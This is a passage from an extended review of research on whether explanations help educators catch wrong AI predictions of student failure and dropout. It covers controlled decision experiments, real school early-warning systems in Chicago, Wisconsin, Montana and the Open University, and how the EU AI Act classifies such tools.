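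The instructor rejected the reasoning behind predictions that were nearly right, but he did not catch any wrong predictions. For the student with the highest exercise score, the four original models predicted between 83 and 86, and the student got 85.

### Studies that measured decisions

Kwakye's thesis also includes a small experiment on decision-making. Participants did simulated tasks, such as identifying at-risk pupils, and a randomly chosen half also received SHAP explanations. Those with explanations identified at-risk pupils with 11% higher accuracy and were more confident (4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.6).

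This is encouraging, but the cause of the difference is unclear. The whole study had only 14 teachers and school leaders, and the thesis does not give the size of each group. It also describes the comparison group inconsistently, in one place as receiving predictions and in another as seeing only raw data about pupils. If that group had no predictions, the other group's advantage may have come from the predictions rather than the explanations. The thesis also does not report results separately for right and wrong predictions, so the group with explanations may simply have followed an accurate model more often.

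*Beyond Scores* (2026) tested trainee teachers on tasks about assessing students. One group received decision support alone, and another also received explanations of why an answer was wrong and how to revise it. Decision support alone reduced some common mistakes but did not reliably prevent serious misjudgements. The group with explanations reported larger gains in reflection. One trainee stopped assuming that a student had not studied after reading in the explanation that the design of the question might be to blame.

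In that example, the explanation led the teacher to correct a mistaken first impression. A teacher checking a prediction has to correct the program's mistakes, and the same willingness to reconsider could make this harder, because a trainee might also give up a correct impression after reading a bad explanation.

In *Ai Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues asked experienced tutors and people who were not tutors to judge whether a tutor had praised a student appropriately. Participants saw GPT-4's verdicts, including wrong ones, explained either in sentences or by highlighted words. GPT-4 was right up to 88% of the time. People did better with this help than without it, but worse than GPT-4 did alone. Since there were only two possible verdicts, they must have rejected right advice more often than they corrected wrong advice.

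No trial published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have given teachers predictions of student performance that the researchers knew were wrong. The closest is a grading experiment by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos. According to EducationHQ's *Teachers more likely to trust AI than humans*, more than 1,300 teachers in Greece saw a student's work with a deliberately wrong grade, labelled as coming from either an AI system or another teacher.

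Teachers were more likely to accept an unfairly harsh grade when they thought it came from AI. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that what the researchers call the grading fairness gap was 22% larger when the grade was labelled as AI's than when it was labelled as a colleague's. Teachers did not fully correct harsh grades from either source.

These teachers had the student's work in front of them and could have marked it themselves. A teacher can't check a prediction of student performance this way, so wrong predictions may be even harder to catch. The experiment compared labels, not explanations, so it does not show whether a rule or a chart would have made the teachers more critical.

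## Decision experiments: whether explanations help people catch wrong predictions

A person who understands an explanation may still accept a wrong prediction. Decision experiments directly test whether explanations help people catch these errors. Researchers show participants a series of cases with a model's predictions, some of them wrong, and randomly choose which participants also see explanations. They count how many wrong predictions each group accepts and how many correct ones it rejects.

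### Why agreement is not accuracy

Researchers need both counts because an explanation can make people agree with a model more often without improving their decisions. Suppose a teacher reviews the predictions for all 200 students in the invented course. The model is right about 170 of them and wrong about 30:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted | 150 of 170 | 160 of 170 |
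| Wrong predictions accepted | 12 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Agreement with the model | 162 of 200 (81%) | 182 of 200 (91%) |
| Correct decisions | 168 of 200 (84%) | 168 of 200 (84%) |

With the explanation, the teacher rejects ten fewer right predictions but accepts ten more wrong ones. The number of correct decisions stays at 168, two fewer than if the teacher had accepted every prediction. The two changes may not be equally serious. In 20 of the 30 wrong predictions, the model missed a failing student. If the ten additional errors are among these, ten students lose a chance of help, whereas wrongly rejecting a "will pass" prediction may lead to nothing worse than an unnecessary conversation.

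Teachers' accuracy can also rise without any improvement in their judgement. Suppose a model gets 170 of 200 predictions right, and an explanation raises a teacher's acceptance rate by 10 percentage points for both right and wrong predictions. The teacher then makes 17 more correct decisions and three more mistakes. The teacher's accuracy rises by seven percentage points, but only because the model is usually right. To find out whether people can catch errors, researchers have to report results for right and wrong predictions separately.

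Some researchers also ask participants for their own decision before showing them the model's, which shows whether a person changed their mind or already agreed with the model. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment that reveals information in stages, so that researchers can separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction.

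### Rules about insulin doses

In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) compared IF-THEN rules with examples in two experiments, each with 45 people. Participants imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and decided whether to take more or less insulin than usual before a meal. A simulated system gave advice based on factors such as sleep, temperature and planned exercise. One group saw no explanation, and another saw a rule with the threshold that had decided the advice. The third saw two past situations, one in which the same advice had proved right and one in which the opposite advice had.

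The first experiment tested understanding by asking participants, after 18 practice cases, to predict the system's advice in 30 new situations and name the factor that would decide it. Compared with the group without explanations, those who had seen rules were better at naming the factor and rated their understanding higher, but they were not significantly better at predicting the advice. Across all participants, these ratings had no relation to how well people predicted the advice (a correlation of −0.007). The task may have been too easy to show much difference between the groups, since even people without explanations named the right factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

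In the second experiment, the system was right only two thirds of the time, and its errors followed a pattern because three of its thresholds were too high. For example, people needed more insulin above 26 degrees, but the system recommended it only above 31. During practice, participants learned after each decision whether they had been right. Someone who read the rule and then saw the advice fail at 28 degrees could have worked out that the threshold was too high, but few real classifiers make errors that are so easy to trace.

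Even so, neither rules nor examples led to significantly more correct decisions, although people followed the advice more often with either one than with no explanation. If accuracy was unchanged, half of the additional advice they followed was wrong, as in the table above. The increase in following advice with rules is a fragile result, because it was only just significant (p = 0.049) and excluding one participant affected it. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. It is good evidence that rules do not automatically help people catch errors, but it only weakly supports the stronger claim that rules cannot help.

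### A readable formula and an overpriced apartment

The apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, described in the opening section, were much larger. In three of the four, people who could see the model's formula were worse at correcting a large error in the predicted price of an apartment, even though they had the information to notice it. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, and everyone could see that the apartment had three bathrooms and only one bedroom.

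People with a model's help estimated the prices of ordinary apartments more accurately than people without it, though less accurately than the model alone. But for a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, which the model also overpriced, people with the model did worse than people without it, and those who could see its formula did worse than those who could not.

In the third experiment, seeing the formula made no difference. Participants had priced every apartment before they saw the model, and their own estimate was on the screen when they made their final decision. In the first two experiments, the screen showed their guess of what the model would predict. People who understood the formula guessed this well, so the price they saw for the unusual apartment was much too high. This may have pulled their final estimate upwards, an effect called anchoring. But anchoring can't be the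 whole explanation, because the fourth experiment left out the guess and the formula still made people worse at correcting the error unless a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking users for their own prediction first, warning them about unusual cases, and hiding the formula until they ask for it. A school could try all three. For example, a dashboard could flag a student with a midterm mark of 95 and 30 absences as unusual, but it could not flag the student who was in hospital, because a mark of 45 and ten absences would look ordinary in the records.

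The experiments did not include decision trees or rule lists, and the researchers note that these might give different results. A rule with two conditions contains fewer numbers than most formulas, so it may be less distracting. But it could have the same effect on a teacher who checks only that the student meets both conditions.

### Predicting dropout in a few seconds

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a teacher's task, which used the Portuguese dropout data. The analysis covers 283 paid online participants, none of whom reported a job that would make them experts in student support. Each participant saw information about 15 students, including grades, family background and debts, and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. They then saw an AI's suggestion, which was right for 11 of the 15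 students, and made a final decision. One group got no explanation. The others got explanations based on feature importance rather than rules, shown as highlighting in the table of student data, as a bar chart or as text.

Participants spent a median of 5.9 seconds on this step, and less than five seconds in 44.8% of cases. These figures may include the group that had no explanation to read. As a hidden test, one explanation included an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who were shown it, 87% did not follow it, even though they had passed an ordinary attention test.

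Spillner and colleagues do not conclude that these people were careless. The instruction was in the explanation for the easiest student, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so nobody had much reason to read it. In general, when the AI agreed with participants, they took about half as long over the final decision and switched to the opposite answer in fewer than 1% of cases. An explanation therefore almost never alerted anyone to an error that they and the AI had both made. A teacher who expects a student to pass, and whose dashboard also predicts a pass, may be just as unlikely to find a problem by reading the explanation.

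When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong, in which case they gave up a correct answer. They could therefore tell right suggestions from wrong ones to some extent. Overall, their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about the same as the AI's 73%.

The format of the explanation seemed to matter most for people without experience of AI. With text, they switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong (73% of the time) as when it was right (77%). People with experience switched 37% of the time when it was wrong and 51% when it was right. The comparison with highlighting is less certain, because Spillner and colleagues tested text and bar charts in a later round with a different AI.

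More reading time would not necessarily solve the problem. People took about four times as long with text explanations as with no explanation, yet the text misled many of them. Final decisions made in under two seconds were right more often (75%) than those that took over 20 seconds (67%), probably because people spend longer on difficult cases. A school therefore can't use the time a teacher spends on a dashboard as evidence that the teacher has checked the prediction.

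### Familiar features and wrong predictions

The features in an explanation also affect whether people accept a prediction. In *Human-crafted Features in Machine Learning Increase Trust but Risk Over-reliance* (Tang and Bosch, 2025), 179 American college students predicted whether other students would pass, using data from OULAD and an engineering course. Some participants saw features designed by experts, such as how many of a student's test scores were above the class average. Others saw features generated by a program, either Featuretools or TSFRESH. A typical TSFRESH feature described the trend in a student's average number of mouse clicks over short sequences of actions.

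The models were all between 70% and 75% accurate. Participants first saw only the feature values, then the model's prediction, and later the importance of the features and a SHAP chart. The table gives the average number of decisions of each type:

| Source of the features | Wrong predictions accepted | Right predictions rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.41 | 0.88 | 8.71 |
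| Featuretools | 2.34 | 1.76 | 7.89 |
| TSFRESH | 1.81 | 3.42 | 6.77 |

Participants made the most correct decisions with the experts' features, but they also accepted the most wrong predictions. Tang and Bosch suggest that familiar features may make people overconfident that they understand the model, and so less likely to look for errors. They had expected people to defer to the programs' features instead, because those features looked sophisticated.

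The size of the problem is hard to judge because the paper gives the averages as out of 36 rounds, nine of them with wrong predictions, but each row adds up to 12. The averages therefore probably cover 12 decisions, three of them with wrong predictions. If so, people who saw the experts' features accepted about 90% of right predictions and 80% of wrong ones. Those who saw TSFRESH features accepted 62% and 60%, so they could barely tell right predictions from wrong ones. Familiar features helped people do this a little, but mostly made them accept more predictions of both kinds. Accepting every prediction would have given nine correct decisions out of 12, slightly more than the average with the experts' features.

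All the groups saw the same types of explanation, so the experiment does not show what the explanations contributed. It does suggest a risk for rules, which developers usually write with familiar features such as marks and absences. These features make a rule easier to understand, but they also make a wrong prediction sound reasonable. Rushing does not explain why participants accepted the errors, since they spent longer on the experts' features (about 32 seconds) than on the others (23 to 25 seconds).

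### Counterfactuals and ranges

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, tested more types of explanation. Their 288 online participants decided whether to approve loans. Some had no AI help, some saw only the AI's prediction with its confidence and accuracy, and the rest also saw an explanation: an anchor rule, a SHAP chart, a set of similar applications, or three counterfactuals. The AI was wrong in three of the eight main cases.

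Counterfactual explanations improved participants' accuracy, but rules and feature-importance explanations did not. Cau and Spano had expected feature importance to work best. Although participants found counterfactuals harder to understand, they followed the AI's correct predictions more often with these explanations. This is a benefit, though it is different from catching the AI's errors.

Participants also followed the AI more often when its stated confidence was high, whereas Lünich and Keller's students largely ignored the overall accuracy figure. Following the high-confidence predictions was a poor strategy in this experiment, because the researchers had chosen cases so that the AI was wrong in two of the four high-confidence ones but only one of the four low-confidence ones. A school that displays a confidence score should check that predictions with high scores are right more often,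 or the score may influence teachers more than it should.

An ordinary counterfactual for a flagged student might be a midterm mark of 54 and six absences. An interval counterfactual gives ranges instead, such as a mark of 52 to 60 and four to seven absences. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared both types with feature importance and with no explanation. Their 236 online participants estimated Dutch house prices in three stages:

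| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Estimate the price after seeing the AI's prediction | Estimates were more accurate with intervals than with no explanation |
| Guess what the AI would predict | No significant difference between the groups |
| Choose whether the AI or the participant should set the price | People with intervals chose the AI more often than those with no explanation |

Only the intervals produced significantly better results than no explanation. The differences between the types of explanation were not significant, so this does not prove that intervals are better than single counterfactuals. Single counterfactuals also seemed to improve the price estimates slightly (p = 0.079).

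Röber and colleagues interpret the first result as better understanding of the model, but intervals made no difference in the second task, which tested understanding more directly. In a study of 200 people and a program that classified the sentiment of texts, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026, *Perceived System Predictability*) similarly found that explanations changed how predictable the program seemed, but not how well people predicted its output.

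The third result shows that people trusted the AI enough to let it decide, which is better evidence of trust than a rating. Letting the AI decide was often a good choice, since participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. However, the advantage of intervals disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features. The experiment also did not vary the model's accuracy, so we don't know whether people shown intervals would have stopped choosing the AI if it had been inaccurate.

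### When explanations did help

Examples have sometimes helped people do better than either they or the AI did alone. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), participants predicted people's income and classified short biographies. With examples, they followed the AI more often when it was right and stayed as accurate when it was wrong. Feature-importance explanations made them follow it more often whether it was right or wrong. Buçinca and colleagues' participants also caught more errors with pictures of similar meals than with lists of ingredients.

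Examples do not always help, though. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports no benefit from examples, feature importance or both together, compared with advice alone. In a stock-trading experiment that Cau and Spano describe, people over-relied on a confident but wrong AI more often with examples than with rules or feature importance.

The explanations that helped people resist errors seem to have given them something to compare with the prediction. For the mazes in Fok and Weld's article, this was a path anyone could trace. For the overpriced apartment, it was a note that drew attention to the apartment itself, which is more a warning than an explanation. Similar cases can also provide a comparison if some of them contradict the prediction. A rule on its own gives only the model's reason, which is the same whether the prediction is right or wrong.

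The choice of examples may matter. In van der Waa and colleagues' experiments, one of the two examples was always a case where the same advice had been right, which probably helps explain why people found the examples persuasive. A dashboard would have a similar effect if it showed a flagged student next to one similar student who had failed. If it showed four similar students, one of whom had passed, the teacher would have a reason to look more closely. None of these experiments tested such a display with teachers.

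Counterfactuals seem to have helped by making people more likely to follow correct advice. This is useful when the model is more accurate than the person and most of its predictions are right, but it doesn't help the students the model is wrong about.

### How far the results apply to teachers

The participants in these experiments had little chance of correcting a good model. In the dropout experiment they knew only what was in the table of student data, and their own predictions were less accurate than the AI's. Teachers, however, may know something that is missing from the model's data, as in the hospital example. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues call this the "broken leg problem". A model may accurately predict how often people go to the cinema, but anyone who knows that someone has just broken a leg should ignore its prediction for that person.

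Teachers could therefore catch errors that online participants could not, so the rates at which participants accepted wrong predictions probably don't apply directly to teachers. But people don't always use the extra information they have. In the apartment experiment, the two-feature formula ignored the number of bedrooms, which was on the screen, and many participants still failed to correct the price. Teachers' knowledge can also mislead them, for instance if they underestimate a quiet student. In the dropout experiment, people who had spent longer on their first choice were less willing to change it, and a teacher who has known a student for months may be even less willing, whether the model is right or wrong.

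The consequences of a mistake probably matter too. A participant who misjudges a student in an online study loses at most a small bonus, while a teacher may have to face the student or the parents. This could make teachers read explanations more carefully. But they have less time than paid study participants, and they have to fit a warning about one student around lessons, marking and other students. The Greek teachers who accepted unfairly harsh grades from AI show that professionals do not always correct errors in their own field.

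Schools differ from the experiments in two further ways that may make errors harder to catch. The AI in these experiments was wrong about a quarter to more than a third of the time, often because the researchers wanted enough errors to study. A school's classifier may be wrong less often, and Tang and Bosch cite research showing that people monitor a system less closely after it has been reliable for a long time. Van der Waa and colleagues' participants also learned during practice whether each decision had been right, but a teacher may not find out until the end of the course. Even then, if a student who was predicted to fail gets extra help and passes, the prediction may have been wrong or the help may have worked.

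People's sense of understanding is a poor guide to how well they check predictions. This finding is the most likely to carry over to teachers, because it appeared with insulin doses, meals and texts. It is still unknown whether a rule would help a teacher who has information the model lacks. To find out, researchers could ask teachers to predict their current students' results, show them a classifier's predictions with or without rules, record their final decisions, and compare these with the students' results at the end of the course.

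## Warning systems in schools and universities

Schools and universities began using predictions of failure and dropout before most of the experiments described so far. Their systems range from a rule with two conditions to ensembles of models that nobody can read. They show what educators do with predictions about their own students when they have other work to do and are free to ignore the predictions. But nobody set the systems up to test explanations, so it is often unclear whether the explanation, the prediction or the help that followed caused a change in outcomes.

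### Chicago's ninth-grade rule

In 1999, researchers at the University of Chicago developed a rule to show whether students in their first year of high school were likely to graduate on time. Allensworth and Easton (2005) define and test it in *The On-Track Indicator as a Predictor of High School Graduation*:

```
IF credits earned in ninth grade are 5 or more
   AND semester F grades in core subjects are 1 or fewer
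   THEN on track
ELSE off track
```

The core subjects are English, maths, science and social studies. An F is a fail, and a one-semester course is worth half a credit. Students needed five credits to move up to tenth grade.

Of the students who started high school in 1999, 81% of those on track at the end of ninth grade graduated within four years, compared with 22% of those off track. If 60 of every 100 students are on track, as in 2003–04, these rates give:

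| | Graduated in four years | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On track | 49 | 11 | 60 |
| Off track | 9 | 31 | 40 |

The rule correctly predicts the outcome for 80 of the 100 students, whereas predicting that everyone would graduate would be correct for 58. As a warning, "off track" has a precision of 78% and a recall of 74%. The figures exclude students who dropped out or moved to another school system during ninth grade.

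The rule also predicted graduation much better than earlier test scores did. On-track students had a graduation rate almost 60 percentage points higher than off-track students, while students in the top 60% on eighth-grade tests had a rate 28 points higher than the rest. Only 37% of off-track students with the highest test scores graduated on time, compared with 68% of on-track students with the lowest scores.

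The To&Through Project's *Ninth Grade On-Track* (2025) describes the indicator as more predictive than all other data combined, including test scores, income and race. This claim is too strong if "all other data" includes other ninth-grade results. Allensworth and Easton found that students' ninth-grade averages also correlated strongly with graduation (0.61), and wrote that several such measures would have worked fairly well alone. The rule also succeeds partly because students who earn few credits in ninth grade have to earn more later to reach the 24 required for graduation.

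Teachers can check everything in the rule, which is its main advantage for them. They gave the grades themselves, and they may know why a student failed. Chicago began sending schools regular reports in 2008, and many schools set up teams of ninth-grade teachers to discuss students with low grades or attendance and find out the reasons. Nobody seems to have tested how well these teachers understood the indicator, but working it out takes little more than counting. The most likely mistake is to read "off track" as "will not graduate", since about one in five off-track students did graduate.

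The people who designed the rule also found its main faults. In 2003–04, the share of students on track fell from 62% to 58%, largely because Chicago had started requiring a second maths course for students with low maths scores. These students could earn more credits, but they also had more chances to get a second F. Allensworth and Easton also thought five credits was too low, because students need an average of six a year to graduate on time. They could explain both problems in a few sentences because the rule is short.

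Chicago changed its definition of "on track" in 2024. A student now needs at least 6.5 credits and can fail no more than one semester course, counting both core and non-core subjects. According to the To&Through Project, 86% of first-time ninth-graders were on track in 2024–25, and on-track students are nearly three times as likely to graduate as other students.

This increase is hard to interpret, because Chicago also uses the indicator to judge its schools. A teacher can put a student back on track just by changing an F to a pass, and Allensworth and Easton warned against doing this. The graduation rate rose by 25 percentage points between 2004 and 2024, and test scores and college enrolment rose too, so more generous marking is unlikely to explain the whole increase. But without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the rule.

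### Attendance, behaviour and course performance

Many other American schools use separate thresholds for attendance, behaviour and course performance, known as the ABC indicators. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) cites a federal survey in which 52% of respondents reported having some kind of early-warning system by 2014–15. The State of Michigan's *Michigan EWIMS Implementation Guide* recommends flagging a student who misses 10% of school time or has one suspension. Other indicators cover failed courses, low grades and missing credits.

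Each flag comes with a reason that a teacher can check. In a school year of 180 days, a student with 18 absences reaches the attendance threshold. A teacher who knows that the student spent those days in hospital can decide that the usual help for poor attendance is unsuitable. But a list of flags does not show how likely the student is to drop out, or whether a suspension matters more than a failed course. The thresholds also differ between systems. In Wisconsin, the same 18 absences would have put the student at "moderate" risk for attendance, because "high" began above 20.

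Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (2017), in *Getting students on track for graduation*, tested a programme based on such thresholds, the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System (EWIMS). The trial covered 73 schools and about 38,000 students in three Midwestern states. The researchers randomly chose about half of the schools to use EWIMS in 2014–15 and compared them with the rest after one year:

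| Share of students with | Effect of EWIMS |
|---|---|
| Chronic absence | Reduced |
| A failed course | Reduced |
| A low grade average | No detectable effect |
| A suspension | No detectable effect |
| Too few credits | No detectable effect |

Because the researchers assigned schools at random, this is better evidence of a benefit than the rise in Chicago's graduation rate. But it covers only one year, so it does not show whether more students graduated. Course failure is also partly a teacher's decision, and teachers in the EWIMS schools knew that the programme monitored it. A similar trial in 41 schools over two years led to similar conclusions, according to Perdomo and colleagues.

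The trial tested a whole programme, and the flags were only one part of it. As REL Midwest's *Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System* explains, a school first forms a team and sets up the software. The team then reviews and interprets the data, assigns help to students, monitors their progress and evaluates the process. Schools in the comparison group did not adopt this programme, so the reduction in absences could have come from the regular meetings, the help or the extra attention to attendance. To find out whether readable flags matter, researchers would have to give all schools the same meetings and help but show only half of them the reasons for each flag.

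A team might reject a flag when interpreting the data, because this step includes asking teachers and parents for more information. The trial compared results for whole schools, so it does not show how often teams rejected flags or whether they were right to do so. Many teams may have had little time to interpret the data. The American Institutes for Research, which ran the trial, reports in *New Study Shows Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System Helps Get Students on Path to Graduation* that schools found the programme hard to implement fully, partly because it took so much time.

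### Montana's risk score

Montana combines similar information into a single score. *Montana Early Warning System for Dropout Prevention* (Clausen, Stoddard and Hill, 2026) describes a logistic regression that estimates each student's probability of dropping out from attendance, in-school suspensions, grades, credits and changes of school. The model leaves out race, disability and family income. A person could read the formula but would need a calculator to apply it to a student.

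The system labels students "at risk" when their predicted probability of dropping out is above 15%, and "extremely at risk" from 35%. If the probabilities are accurate, a student just above the first threshold has about an 85% chance of staying, so a teacher who thinks a flagged student will probably stay may be agreeing with the model. A low threshold makes sense if help takes few resources and schools want to miss few students who would drop out.

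Montana's schools can choose whether to use the system and how often to upload new data. Graduation rates improved in schools that used it intensively, compared with schools that did not use it and with students in the same schools who received no analysis. But Clausen and colleagues found that schools used it more when their leaders had a clear vision for it and put more emphasis on relationships and professional development, so these schools might have improved without the scores. The analysis of graduation rates ends in 2019, before the pandemic. When the researchers interviewed staff from 15 schools in 2022, nine of the schools were using the state's system and four had switched to commercial ones.

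### What Wisconsin's educators saw

Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction (DPI) launched its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012. It used ensembles of models, including random forests and boosted trees, to predict whether students in the middle grades would graduate from high school on time. The models used more than 40 features, covering test scores, attendance and discipline as well as race, gender, family income and the school. High-school counsellors mainly used the predictions to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first.

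Wisconsin DPI's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* lists what educators could see about each student:

| Item | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Score | Estimated chance of graduating on time, from 0 to 100 |
| Margin of error | Uncertainty about the score |
| Overall risk | High if the score plus the margin is below 78.5, low if the score minus the margin is above 78.5, otherwise moderate |
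| Attendance | High risk above 20 days absent, moderate from 12.5 to 20 |
| Discipline | High risk from 3 days of suspension or expulsion, moderate for shorter suspensions of more than half a day |
| Mobility | High risk after more than one change of school in a year, moderate after one |
| Test results | Risk level of students with similar scores |

DPI calculated the last four items separately, using simple thresholds, although they look like reasons for the overall risk. None of them covered race, income or the school. In principle, a student could be at low risk on all four and still be at high risk overall, and the dashboard would not have shown a counsellor why. The help page mentioned that the score also used the school and "a combination of student demographic attributes", but did not name the attributes. A Wisconsin DPI information sheet listed only attendance, discipline, mobility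 and test results as the data the system used.

DPI explained the score clearly but incorrectly, telling educators that a student with a score of 60 resembled earlier students of whom 60% had graduated on time. Perdomo and colleagues compared the scores with actual outcomes and found that they consistently underestimated students' chances of graduating. The graduation rate was about 80% both for non-White students with a score of about 60 and for White students with a score of about 35. A counsellor who understood and relied on DPI's explanation would therefore have been too pessimistic about both groups.

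The margin of error was also about 3 points for nearly every student, although its position next to each score made it look specific to that student. Counsellors therefore could not use it to identify unusual students whose predictions were especially doubtful.

Some of DPI's notes were more helpful for checking a prediction. DPI warned that a student without a score might still be at risk, and that the school should find out why the score was missing. This avoids a problem with default rules, which can give a student with missing data the prediction "will pass". DPI also explained that the state held no exams in spring 2020 because of the pandemic, so the 2020–21 scores for eighth-graders relied on tests they had taken in sixth grade. A teacher who knew how a student had done since then had good reason to question the score.

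### How often Wisconsin's warnings were wrong

Perdomo and colleagues evaluated the predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders:

| Label | Share of students | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 11% | Just under 70% |
| Moderate risk | 6% | 83% |
| Low risk | The rest | Nearly 97% |

Wisconsin's system ranked students reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.80, but more than two thirds of the students it labelled high risk graduated on time. In Chicago, only 22% of off-track students graduated on time. The comparison is not quite fair to Wisconsin, because only about one student in ten there fails to graduate on time, so any warning is more likely to be a false alarm. Wisconsin also made its predictions before students had any high-school grades.

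Some of the high-risk students may have graduated because the warning led to help. To estimate this effect, Perdomo and colleagues compared students on either side of the cutoff between moderate and high risk. With a margin of 3 points, a student with a score of 75.4 was at high risk and one with 75.6 was at moderate risk. The two were almost identical, so any sudden difference in graduation rates at the cutoff probably came from the label.

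Students just inside the high-risk group were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate on time than those just outside it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6, so there may have been no effect. Although the analysis included only districts that logged on at least once a year, it could not show whether counsellors ignored the label or had good reason to disagree with it, or whether the help did not work. The estimate also applies only to students near the cutoff.

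Race made the errors more controversial. In April 2023, an investigation by Todd Feathers for The Markup, a news organisation, reported that false alarms were more common for Black and Hispanic students than for White students. This seems to conflict with Perdomo and colleagues' finding that the scores were closer to the truth for non-White students. Both can be true, because there are two ways to count false alarms. Here is an invented example with 100 students in each group and graduation rates close to Wisconsin's in 2019–20:

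| | Black students | White students |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 75 | 94 |
| Flagged | 40 | 5 |
| Flagged but graduated | 20 | 4 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 50% | 80% |
| Share of graduates who had been flagged | 27% | 4% |

A flag here is more often correct for a Black student than for a White one, yet a Black student who is going to graduate is about six times as likely to be flagged as a White student who is. A counsellor deciding whether to believe a flag needs to know how often flags are correct, while a student worried about being labelled has more reason to care how often future graduates are flagged.

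Perdomo and colleagues found a different disadvantage for non-White students. If a school helped the students with the lowest scores first, White students would get help before non-White students with the same real chance of graduating, because the scores underestimated White students' chances more.

Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools needed individual predictions. Individual features such as test scores only slightly improved a model that already had information about a student's school and district. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. They therefore suggest directing help to schools and districts instead, although they warn that this may not work in places less segregated than Wisconsin. Their result also means that counsellors may have learned more from a flag about where a student had gone to school than about the student.

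Educators were unlikely to discover these faults from the dashboard. A counsellor would have had to wait four years to see whether a prediction was right, and would then have seen results for only one school's students. The public learned of the problems from journalists and university researchers who had data on many students. In *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, García Mathewson (2023) writes that educators had not received proper training in what the labels meant, and that some students found them stigmatising. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Black students from Wisconsin describe their shock at learning that the system existed and used their race.

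DPI told García Mathewson in September 2023 that it had been hearing concerns for some time and was considering changes. It withdrew the predictions on October 12. In its letter to school districts, DPI said it was doing so to explore tools that "meet the current needs of school staff", and did not mention race or false alarms. In August 2026, the department's website still described the predictions as unavailable and advised schools to use local data.

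### OU Analyse and the educators who did not use it

In 2014, the Open University in Britain, whose student records make up OULAD, introduced OU Analyse, a system that predicts which students are at risk so that their teachers can offer help. Kizilcec (2023) summarises the university's evaluations in *To Advance AI Use in Education, Focus on Understanding Educators*. Disadvantaged students could gain substantially when educators actively used the system, but only a fraction of educators were willing to use it, and many of them could not use it effectively.

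The gains are encouraging, but they do not show that educators recognised wrong predictions. An educator who contacts every flagged student may help many of them without checking whether any of the flags are correct. Educators who choose to use a new system may also be more attentive to their students in general, which makes it harder to tell how much of the gains came from the system.

The decision experiments could not reveal the problem of low use, because their participants had to look at the predictions, whereas a teacher at work can leave the dashboard closed. Automation bias is then less of a concern than algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust a person over an algorithm and to lose trust in the algorithm quickly when it makes a mistake. Kizilcec considers algorithm aversion especially likely with predictions about students, because people tend to prefer human judgement when a task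 requires attention to an individual.

Better explanations might persuade more educators to use such systems, particularly when a prediction contradicts what they expect. But Kizilcec points out that it is unclear whether educators resist because they lack explanations or because they distrust algorithms in general. He also warns that trying to maximise trust could lead to over-reliance. A university could judge an explanation partly by how many educators return to the dashboard, but it would also need to know what they do when they disagree with its predictions.

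### Records of overrides

None of these systems seems to have produced a published record of which predictions educators rejected and whether they were right to do so. Wisconsin came closest. DPI encouraged schools to combine the scores with their own information, and many schools already had their own lists of at-risk students. Clune and Knowles (2016), in *Delivery of State-provided Predictive Analytics to Schools*, report that some students appeared only on the state's list and others only on the school's, and that many schools knew about the differences.

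The state could have used these disagreements to compare educators' judgement with the model's predictions. Clune and Knowles proposed a dashboard on which schools could add or remove names and record the help each student received. If the state had kept the original and edited lists, it could have checked four years later which removed students had graduated and which added students had not.

Nearly 70% of Wisconsin's high-risk students graduated on time, so such a record would show that counsellors had skill only if more than that share of the students they removed from the list graduated on time. A correct warning could also look like a false alarm if the student graduated because of the help they received. The names that schools added would be just as important, because they would show whether counsellors could find students the model had missed.

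## What European law asks of the person who oversees a prediction

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires that people who oversee "high-risk" AI systems be able to interpret, doubt and reject an output. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose, regardless of how complex it is or how often it is wrong. The duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, and on the deployer, which uses it, such as a school that buys a dashboard. A university that builds and uses its own predictor is both.

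### Which school systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. In education, these are admitting or assigning people to schools or courses, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a person will receive, and detecting cheating in tests. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples of each. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, such guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities are expected to follow them.

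A tool that assigns pupils to a level of education is the clearest case of a high-risk system. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that recommends whether a new student should join a beginner, intermediate or advanced class. It is high-risk even if a teacher makes the final decision, because the teacher's involvement does not change the tool's purpose.

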